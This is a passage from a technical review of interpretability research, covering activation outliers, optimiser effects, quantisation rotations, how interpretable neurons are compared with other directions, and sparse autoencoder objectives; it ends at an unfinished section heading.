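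Normalisation also contributes to outliers, although Elhage et al. seemed to have ruled it out. He et al. confirmed that outliers still appear when normalisation has no learned scales. But the outliers shrank when they removed the normalisation steps around the residual stream and made other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, the average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the modified one, with about the same loss. Normalisation without learned scales treats all rotations alike, so it can't itself favour the standard axes, but it can greatly strengthen a preference that comes from elsewhere, such as from Adam.

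He and colleagues connect this to how similar the activations of different tokens are. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each coordinate, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If $K$ is their kurtosis, then

$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^\top\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side is large when different tokens have similar activations. Rotating the axes doesn't change it, but does change how the total is divided between the two terms on the left. For example, if two tokens both have activations $(1, 1)$, then $K = 1$ and each term on the left is 8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes both tokens' activations to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, so $K = 2$ and the terms are 16 and 0.

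So when activations become very similar, the total on the right grows, and either the kurtosis or the correlations between coordinates must grow with it. In models that He and colleagues trained with Adam, the kurtosis often grew, though they acknowledge that the equation doesn't force this outcome. In one model, the layer with the most extreme outliers, with a kurtosis above 1,000, was also the one where different tokens had the most similar activations. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that an optimiser with separate step sizes is poor at moving the total into the correlations, while SOAP's rotation makes this easier. It supports the argument with a bound on how fast kurtosis can grow in one small step.

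### Muon and larger models

Muon is a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices. It takes the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$ of a matrix's averaged gradient and replaces every singular value with 1, so that the update is proportional to $UV^\top$. Rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way, so Muon has no built-in preference for the standard axes. Its use is spreading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used it for pretraining, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2 was trained with a variant. Findings about privileged bases in older models may not carry over to models trained with Muon or its variants.

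Developers usually keep Adam for some parts of the network, including the embeddings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each and measured excess kurtosis. They changed the optimiser and also tried two changes to the architecture: a single learned scale in each normalisation step, and extra matrices next to the embeddings that can spread outliers over many coordinates.

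| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and one architectural change | 67 or 703, depending on the change |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both changes | 0.04 |

When Park and colleagues trained a model on a trillion tokens with both changes, the kurtosis also stayed near zero. But replacing Adam in most of the network made little difference by itself, and outliers remained even when Muon trained the embeddings too, so Adam is not the only possible source. Elhage and colleagues also found outliers when they removed the separate normalisation scales but kept Adam, so removing one source of asymmetry isn't a fair test of that source if another remains.

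The optimiser can also affect how sparse a network appears. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found much sparser activations in models trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, than in models trained with Muon. The measure was the sum of the absolute values of an activation vector's coordinates, divided by $\sqrt d$ times the vector's length. It is 1 when all coordinates have equal magnitude and $1/\sqrt d$ when only one is non-zero. A difference in this measure between two models may therefore reflect their optimisers rather than the complexity of what they compute.

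### Rotating before rounding

Much of the research on outliers is motivated by quantisation, the common practice of storing a finished model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and computation to run. A simple 4-bit method divides the largest magnitude in a vector by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of that step. For the vector (21, 1, 1, 1), the step is 3, so the method returns (21, 0, 0, 0) and loses the three small values.

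The four-dimensional rotation that turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½) also turns this vector into (12, 10, 10, 10). The rounding step is now 12/7, or about 1.7, and rounding gives approximately (12, 10.3, 10.3, 10.3). Rotating back gives (21.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), so the small values are approximately preserved. The rotation loses no information, but it greatly changes the result of rounding because rounding treats each coordinate separately.

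QuaRot applies random rotations of this type to a language model, while SpinQuant learns the rotations. *KurTail*, by Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, learns them by minimising kurtosis. Park and colleagues tested QuaRot and SpinQuant on a model trained with Adam and on the one that combined Muon with both architectural changes. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after 4-bit quantisation.

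| Method | Trained with Adam | Muon and both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

The model trained with Adam was useless after simple rounding but worked well after rotation. It could therefore perform the outlier coordinates' function, whatever that was, in another basis.

When networks are trained with different optimisers, the damage from quantisation doesn't measure how strongly each network favours its axes, as Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Outliers*. They trained models with six optimisers until all had the same loss, then quantised them to 4 bits. Muon produced the smallest outliers, relative to the median coordinate, and Shampoo the largest. Yet at 760 million parameters, average accuracy after quantisation was 59.3 percent with Shampoo, 59.2 with AdamW and 50.0 with Muon. Vlassis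 and colleagues explain that outlier measures describe a single layer and don't capture how errors accumulate through the rest of the network.

Shampoo's outliers are also hard to explain if Adam alone is the cause. Singh proves that Shampoo, like Muon, treats all rotations of the coordinates alike, and He et al. had found fewer outliers with a method similar to Shampoo. These results may not conflict, because He et al. and Vlassis et al. used different architectures, and Vlassis et al. measured outliers near the network's output. Still, an optimiser's symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that a model will be free of outliers.

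The optimiser seems to matter less in fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon on eight tasks and found that Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on only four of them and that the two optimisers produced nearly identical weight distributions.

### Activation functions that move the preferred directions

The nonlinearity may also cause alignment in a network's hidden layers. George Bird tested this by designing nonlinearities with different preferred directions. The experiments used autoencoders, small networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Bird trained them by gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, to keep the optimiser from adding other preferred directions.

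Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, applies tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, along a chosen set of directions instead of along the neurons' axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions. To see where the activations lie, the method takes two of these directions, $\hat b_\alpha$ and $\hat b_\beta$, and sweeps a cone around the plane that contains them. At each angle $\theta$, it records the share of activations inside the cone:

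$$f(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of activations } x \text{ with } \hat x\cdot R(\theta)\,\hat b_\alpha \ge 0.9}{\text{number of activations}},$$

where $\hat x$ is $x$ scaled to length 1 and $R(\theta)$ rotates the cone's axis within the plane. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a cone that reaches about 26 degrees from its axis. If the activations cluster around the chosen directions, the share rises each time the cone passes one of them.

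The activations clustered around the chosen directions in the trained networks but not in the untrained ones, and Bird found no alignment with the ordinary neuron axes. There was no nonlinearity before the layer that Bird measured, so the function couldn't have aligned the activations directly. Training must have produced the alignment by adjusting the earlier weights. The activations didn't cluster around every chosen direction. In some planes, the peaks contained around 90 percent of the data, while in many others the share was close to zero.

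Bird then tried a nonlinearity with no preferred directions at all. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compares ordinary tanh with an isotropic version, one that treats all directions alike. It changes only a vector's length:

$$f(x) = \tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

The two functions agree only on vectors that lie along an axis. Ordinary tanh turns (3, 1) into about (1.00, 0.76), which is 19 degrees closer to the diagonal. The isotropic version gives about (0.95, 0.32), which points in the same direction as (3, 1).

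With ordinary tanh, the activations tended to collapse into separate clusters arranged according to the function's symmetry, while with isotropic tanh they stayed more continuously spread out. Variants of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, showed the same pattern in a similar comparison. Isotropic networks can still form clusters if clusters suit the data, so the extra clusters in the ordinary networks came at least partly from the activation function. In preliminary results, networks with more clustering reconstructed images slightly less accurately.

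These experiments used small autoencoders, and it isn't clear how strong the effect is in a large transformer, where normalisation, the optimiser and the nonlinearity may each favour different axes. But they show that a nonlinearity can create alignment by itself, and that the alignment moves with the nonlinearity's axes. Bird cautions that alignment over a whole data set suggests, but doesn't establish, that single directions represent single concepts.

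In an isotropic network, even the number of connections depends on the choice of axes. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, writes a layer's weight matrix as $W = R\Lambda Q^\top$, where $R$ and $Q$ are rotations and $\Lambda$ is diagonal. Rotating before an isotropic function gives the same result as rotating after it, so the neighbouring layers can absorb $R$ and $Q$, which isn't possible with ordinary nonlinearities such as ReLU. The layer then connects each unit to only one unit in the next layer. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs goes from 10,000 weights to 100, and the network still computes exactly the same function. Doing this to every other layer of a deep network removes nearly half the parameters.

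### Directions that depend on the prediction

Outlier coordinates stay the same whatever the input. Guda proposes another kind of privilege, in which the special directions depend on the token the model is about to predict. A language model predicts a token by comparing the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Guda removes the direction of the predicted token's vector from the activations, then sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary between prompts.

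In ten instruction-tuned models, the group that varied most had an effective dimension of about four on a set of short questions, and wider models didn't have larger groups. Guda then scrambled different groups while the models continued stories. Scrambling the group that varied most changed the first token for 64 percent of prompts. When Guda scrambled the next group, the text typically matched the original for several tokens. When Guda scrambled a random group of 12 directions, it typically matched for more than 20.

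If an engineer rotates the residual stream and adjusts the weights to match, the tokens' vectors rotate too, so these directions have the advantage of surviving the change of coordinates, while outlier coordinates disappear. But the evidence that the predicted token matters is weaker. Guda reports that the token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Scrambling high-variance directions should also disturb a model more than scrambling random ones, whatever the model predicts. Guda lists repeating the analysis with other tokens as an open test. Even if the result holds up, it won't provide a fixed set of components to count, because the starting direction changes with each prediction.

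### What equal performance implies

Elhage and colleagues concluded that alignment with the residual stream's axes is a side effect of training, not something transformers need. Their rotated models had no outliers in the stream and predicted text equally well. Two models that are equally good at the same task can therefore have very different numbers of large coordinates in the stream. The lower number would be a real fact about the model, but it would mostly reflect its training.

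The choice of axes can still affect how fast a network learns. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues rotated the coordinates in which Adam works without changing the network. Mixing all the weights in a random rotation slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16 percent and that of an image transformer by 96 percent. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron caused no significant slowdown. Elhage and colleagues' rotations were also limited, because they affected only the side of each matrix that faces the residual stream and never mixed weights from different layers.

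When Maes and colleagues rotated each layer's weights using the singular value decomposition of its gradient, GPT-2 learned faster than it did in the standard coordinates. So even where Adam benefits from the standard coordinates, that isn't evidence that they match the parts of the computation.

In Elhage and colleagues' models, each MLP layer still applied its nonlinearity along the usual neuron axes, so equal performance shows only that the residual stream's axes are dispensable. Bird's isotropic networks suggest that small autoencoders can also do without special neuron axes, but only if they are built that way. Once a network has been trained with ReLU, rotating the values that enter the nonlinearity generally changes what the network computes. The neurons' axes are therefore part of how that network works, even if a different network could have done the same job without them.

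## Are neurons simpler units than other directions?

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but that doesn't make the neurons easy to describe. A neuron could be essential to the computation and still respond to many unrelated things, while some other direction could be described in one word. Researchers have compared neurons with other directions since at least 2013, and their answers depend on which directions they chose and what they measured.

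### Image models

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the single neurons did not seem any easier to interpret.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes a stricter test on AlexNet, an early image classifier. The researchers took a fixed list of visual concepts and counted how many matched some unit in one of AlexNet's layers. Then they rotated the layer's activations at random and counted again. The count fell, and larger rotations reduced it more, even though a rotation loses no information. If neurons were readable only because most directions are, the rotation should have made no difference.

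The disagreement may come from how directions are judged. Someone who looks at the images that most strongly activate a random direction can usually find something the images have in common, and can choose how to describe it after seeing them. With a fixed list of concepts, the possible descriptions are set in advance.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. In one late layer, it took 2,782 neurons to account for 80 percent of the variance, but only 42 principal components. In most layers, removing the leading principal components also reduced accuracy more than removing the leading neurons. To compare readability, they showed 22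 people two series of images for each direction, one in order and one shuffled, and asked which was in order. In every layer, people did better on average with principal components than with neurons.

By definition, no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can account for more variance than the first 42 principal components, so only the size of the gap is informative. A direction can also account for most of the variance without affecting the output. In the absolute-value network, if $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the first principal component is $v$, which accounts for exactly 80 percent of the variance even though the output doesn't depend on it. The ablations show that AlexNet's leading components do affect its output, but Dey and colleagues measured activations before ReLU had set any of them to zero, and neurons might have done better afterward.

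Interpretability also drops quickly after the leading principal components. *Autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that, in a language model, roughly the first 30 of 2,048 were highly interpretable and the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. Principal components summarise a layer well but don't provide a readable list of its parts.

### Circuits made of neurons

In language models, the main rivals to neurons have been the features of sparse autoencoders. Many researchers took it for granted that explaining a behaviour with neurons would take far more components. Arora and colleagues tested this in their experiment on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference, $m$, as the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. The faithfulness of a circuit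 $C$ in a model $M$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the preference when every component outside the circuit has its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every component does. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and the components outside it score 0 on the same formula.

Nobody can try every possible circuit, so they estimated each component's effect on $m$ and kept the components with the largest effects. With integrated gradients, a standard estimation method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. They then switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinearities with linear approximations during estimation. About 200 neurons now gave nearly perfect scores, and the gap closed. They ran the same final test on the unmodified model for circuits found by either method, so part of the SAEs'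 apparent advantage had come from the search. The size of the smallest circuit found is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one that exists.

The comparison also depends on the counting rules. Arora and colleagues allowed a circuit to include an SAE's reconstruction error as one node. The error is a whole vector that can contain anything the SAE missed, so counting it as one component is a mild version of treating the entire network as one component named "abs". This rule favours the SAEs, which makes the neurons' result more impressive. But a small set of neurons can have many connections. When Arora and colleagues also counted connections, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

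They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the answer changed as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and scaling each of the other groups except "state" also changed the answer as expected. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

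This is good evidence that some neurons have a readable role, but weaker evidence that the whole computation is readable, because the 23 neurons were selected from the 257 that passed the threshold for importance. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### A smaller share or a smaller number

A circuit explains one task, but Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons matter for text in general. In their mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each MLP layer consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

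In a random basis, by comparison, the axes have no relation to the features, so the coordinates would look like draws from a Gaussian. By a rough calculation, the largest 7.8 percent of them would contain only about 38 percent of the vector's squared length. Zeroing the rest would discard the other 62 percent, which would probably do much more damage, although squared length doesn't translate directly into loss.

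The same calculation gives little evidence that the neuron basis is special in small models. The smallest Gemma 3 model has to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In a random basis, the largest 37.9 percent of the coordinates would already contain about 86 percent of the squared length.

In the other three families of dense models (models without a router) that inneratom-ai tested, the share also falls and the number rises, as in Gemma 3.

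| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of units that are active is the better measure for comparing a basis with its rotations, because both have the same number of axes. But the number of active units better reflects how much work an explanation takes. Explaining one word from the largest Gemma 3 model means accounting for 286,000 active neurons, even though another million are idle.

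Description length gives a third answer. Stating which $k$ of $n$ neurons are needed takes about $n\,H(k/n)$ bits, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is about 35,000 bits per token for the smallest Gemma 3 model and about a million for the largest. The total grows 28-fold, although the bits per neuron fall from 0.96 to 0.75.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the share also depends on which neurons are in the denominator. Tigges and colleagues did not apply their rule to one shared expert that is active on every token. According to inneratom-ai, counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent, or to 12 percent if one ranks all the active neurons together. Counting the experts that the router did not choose would make the share far smaller, since all their neurons are idle.

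The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead, so the sorting accounts for much of the apparent selectivity. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

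### Counting a neuron's jobs

A basis in which few neurons are active is still hard to read if each neuron does many things. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. From preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

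In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference is very large, but it doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become, because the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed.

Counting poles is reasonable, because positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions. But it changes what counts as one unit. A neuron that responded to the *Titanic* when positive and to tax law when negative could be counted as one unit with two functions or as two single-function units. In the absolute-value network, the rotated coordinate $v$ is positive when $x$ is negative and negative when $x$ is positive, so its two poles are the two neurons, apart from a constant. An analyst who counts poles can therefore start with a rotated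 direction and end up with the neurons.

Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's causal roles instead of its topics. Each time a neuron fires, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. For example, one neuron's main mode involves Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

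Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". Much past research used automated descriptions of when a neuron fires, and a description of that type for this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron therefore looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has a single effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

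One of the three results counts poles, another counts neurons and the third counts occasions, so they may not agree as closely as they seem to. A neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated concept when it is negative never promotes both at once. It therefore passes Shone and Dunlap's test every time, and Cammarata could count it as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two unrelated functions.

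### Texts that nobody has examined

A description of a neuron is a generalisation from the texts that someone has examined. Tigges and colleagues tested theirs in three ways.

- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random passages.
- **Simulation.** They removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
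- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these, because the rest of the network has to run on the predicted activations. Detection is much easier, since random passages are rarely similar to the ones that activate the neuron. A judge could tell passages about the *Titanic* from random ones without knowing whether the neuron also fires on other ships.

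*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that SAEs score about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones, so it recommends routine comparison with random baselines. The same precaution makes sense for neurons.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that the findings of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues depend on the texts they used. People want interpretability mainly to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and neurons that look tidy on ordinary text may not look tidy in those situations. The paper suggests testing on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

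This is nearly Goodman's original problem. The descriptions "fires on the *Titanic*" and "fires on the *Titanic* in ordinary text and on something else in jailbreaks" fit the same observations if nobody has looked at jailbreaks. Researchers can test jailbreaks now, though, whereas they would have to wait to observe emeralds after $t$.

Even within ordinary text, a neuron's rare functions are easy to miss. If a second function accounted for one in a thousand of its firings, a sample of 100 firings would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

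Reading the weights directly avoids having to choose texts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) multiply a neuron's weight vector $w$ by $U$, the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. If the scores have high kurtosis, the neuron is strongly connected to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest. In two language models, neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single clear concept tended to have unusually high kurtosis. The typical one ranked above 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons in one model and above 95 percent in the other.

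Their method, ROTATE, tries to split other neurons into directions with this property. It rotates $w$ into a new vector $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The term with $\lambda$ rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises turning away from the original neuron. The penalty is needed because a rotation can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length. After finding one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, ROTATE excludes the tokens that contributed most to it and searches again. Like Guda's directions, the channels survive a rotation of the whole residual stream, because $U$ rotates too.

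To test each channel, a language model wrote some texts that matched the channel's description and some that didn't, and the neuron was checked for stronger firing on the matching ones. Depending on the layer, 46 to 71 percent of the channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 percent of SAE features and 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were built to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split neurons. A standard ICA algorithm did no better than chance. Removing one channel from a neuron's weights suppressed the neuron's response to some texts but not others.

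Directions more specific than a neuron can therefore be readable and have causal effects. But Avrahamy and colleagues chose to have ROTATE search 50 times for each weight vector, so 50 isn't a count of the neuron's functions. The channels also don't stay separate inside the network. On the input side, the neuron adds their contributions before applying the nonlinearity, and later layers receive only the resulting activation.

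### What counts as one thing

Cammarata grants that the 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on "what you view as 'one thing'". The *Titanic* neuron's weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An analyst could count the neuron's activations as three or four things or group them all as "the age of steamships". Expressions with the same meaning in two languages could likewise count as one thing or two.

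The choice of concepts can also reverse a ranking by simplicity. One famous neuron, for example, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who sorts pictures by object will say that it detects two things, while someone who sorts them by viewpoint could say that it detects only fronts.

That description sounds acceptable because "front" is an ordinary word. We could call a picture "cront" if it shows a cat from the front or a car from behind. If every picture shows a cat or a car, from the front or from behind, then "cat" and "cront" can express everything that "cat" and "front" can. A picture shows a front if it shows a cat and is cront, or shows a car and is not cront.

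| What the neuron fires on | Jobs in terms of "cat" and "front" | Jobs in terms of "cat" and "cront" |
|---|---|---|
| Cats from either side | 1 (cats) | 1 (cats) |
| Cats and cars from the front | 1 (fronts) | 2 (cats that are cront, cars that are not) |
| Cats from the front, cars from behind | 2 (cat fronts, car backs) | 1 (cront pictures) |

This has the same structure as Miller's weather example. "Cront" means "cat if and only if front", just as "Minnesotan" means "hot if and only if rainy". Fixing the neurons as the basis settles which activations to count, but we still have to choose which concepts to count when describing them. We can't choose by predictive accuracy, because "cront" and "cat fronts and car backs" predict exactly the same activations.

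To limit how much invented words can shorten a description, an analyst can use one vocabulary for all the neurons and count the definitions of new words in the total length. Defining "cront" for a single neuron then doesn't make the total any shorter. If the word turned out to be needed for thousands of neurons, defining it would shorten the total, which would be a discovery about the network.

The invariance theorem is also more useful for a whole network than for one neuron. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Suppose two analysts start from different vocabularies, both rich enough to define new words and write programs. If translating either vocabulary into the other takes 100,000 bits, the theorem guarantees that the analysts agree about which of two bases has the shorter total description whenever the totals differ by more than 200,000 bits, or about 0.15 bits per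 neuron. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of descriptions predict the activations equally well.

### What causal tests add

Causal tests replace some of the analyst's concepts with facts about the model. "John" is a good description of Shone and Dunlap's neuron partly because it refers to the model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whether the text is about passwords or the Gospels, and the tokens it promotes don't depend on how anyone classifies those topics. They do depend on how the developers divided text into tokens, but that choice is part of the model. The analyst still needs their own concepts to judge whether two promoted tokens are "unrelated".

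Whether to count one job or two for the cat-and-car neuron likewise depends on what later layers do with its activation, not on what we call the pictures. If they respond in the same way to cat faces and car fronts, the network is treating the two as one thing. If they combine the activation with those of other neurons to tell cats from cars, and the two cases then have different effects, it makes more sense to count two jobs.

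Tigges and colleagues base their modes on this idea, but the analyst still has to decide how similar two patterns of influence must be to count as one mode. The patterns are also lists of other neurons, so the method relies on the neuron basis while assessing it. Measuring the effect on the model's predictions avoids this, because predictions don't change when an analyst chooses different internal axes.

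In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later ones to recover, and the circuit became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now reports, based on causal evidence, that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and giving the combination a name would not change that.

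Cammarata thinks why things share a neuron matters much more than what counts as one thing. The proposed answer is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Grouping jobs by how they developed resembles classifying organisms by ancestry instead of appearance. This grouping needs evidence from training, because a person can connect almost any two things after the fact with enough intermediate steps. Cammarata has watched neurons develop this way and reports that the pattern holds in every case examined so far.

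A unit can fail a causal test, as the "state" group did in Arora and colleagues' work, so passing one is informative. But units of different sizes have passed, including a single neuron (Arora and colleagues' "say a capital" neuron), groups of neurons, and channels within a neuron (Avrahamy and colleagues). In practice, the right size may depend on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

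## Counting active features in activation space

The architecture determines what a neuron is, but an SAE learns its components from the activations, and the analyst decides how many it can have. A low active count can therefore require a large dictionary.

### The training objective

An SAE converts an activation vector $x$ into a list of values $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

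$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ prevents negative values, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Researchers often call the dictionary's entries latents, a word that leaves open whether they match anything the network uses. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f).$$

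The first term is the reconstruction error. $S$ measures how active $f$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error to accept for less activity. Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the values in $f$ as $S$. In a newer design, the TopK SAE, the analyst chooses the active count $k$ directly and the SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values.

When $S$ is a sum, halving every value in $f$ and doubling every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by requiring every column to have length 1.

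The objective doesn't include the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same $\lambda$ but different dictionary sizes. The table shows four of them.

| Latents in the dictionary | Average active count | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
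| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest and less than half the error, but its active count is only a quarter higher. The last two SAEs are equally simple by active count alone, although one has eight times as many latents to interpret.

### Elephants and their attributes

Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activations. Fifty directions span this subspace, one for each attribute, such as size, furriness or tail length. The "elephant" direction is the sum of the attribute directions, each multiplied by an elephant's value for that attribute. An analyst can describe the same activations with a dictionary of animals or a dictionary of attributes.

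| | Animal dictionary | Attribute dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the dictionary | 1,000 | 50 |
| Active when the text mentions one animal | 1 | about 50 |
| Connections to a circuit that stores a fact about elephants | 1 | about 50 |
| Connections to a circuit that responds to size | about 1,000 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. The animal dictionary uses fewer active features per activation, and the attribute dictionary has fewer entries in total, so each has the "fewest components" in one sense. An SAE with room for 1,000 latents would tend to learn the animal dictionary, because the objective penalises latent activity but not dictionary size. The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries don't resolve this ambiguity, because they only compare dictionaries of the same size.

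The last two rows concern what the rest of the model does. One circuit might look up where elephants live, and another might use size in the same way for animals, houses and economies. Each dictionary makes one of these circuits look simple and the other complicated.

Putting all 1,050 directions in one dictionary doesn't help. The animal directions already add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute directions, so using both would give twice the activation. Halving every value fixes the reconstruction, but the values no longer equal the quantities the circuits read. The elephant circuit would then get half its input from "elephant" and half from the 50 attributes.

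Both sets of directions play a part in how this imaginary model works, and neither count would reveal that. One could object that the attributes are the real units, because an elephant in this model is only a combination of attributes and can't be represented separately from its size or its trunk. But if a circuit responds to that particular combination, a description in terms of attributes hides a simple fact about the circuit, much as a list of neurons can.

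An analyst could instead choose the shorter description for each input. An ordinary rabbit would be described as "rabbit", and an unusually cute one as "rabbit" plus "cute". The second description uses two components, while either dictionary alone might need dozens. The analyst would need a rule for choosing between descriptions, and the standard SAE objective doesn't provide one.

### What larger dictionaries add

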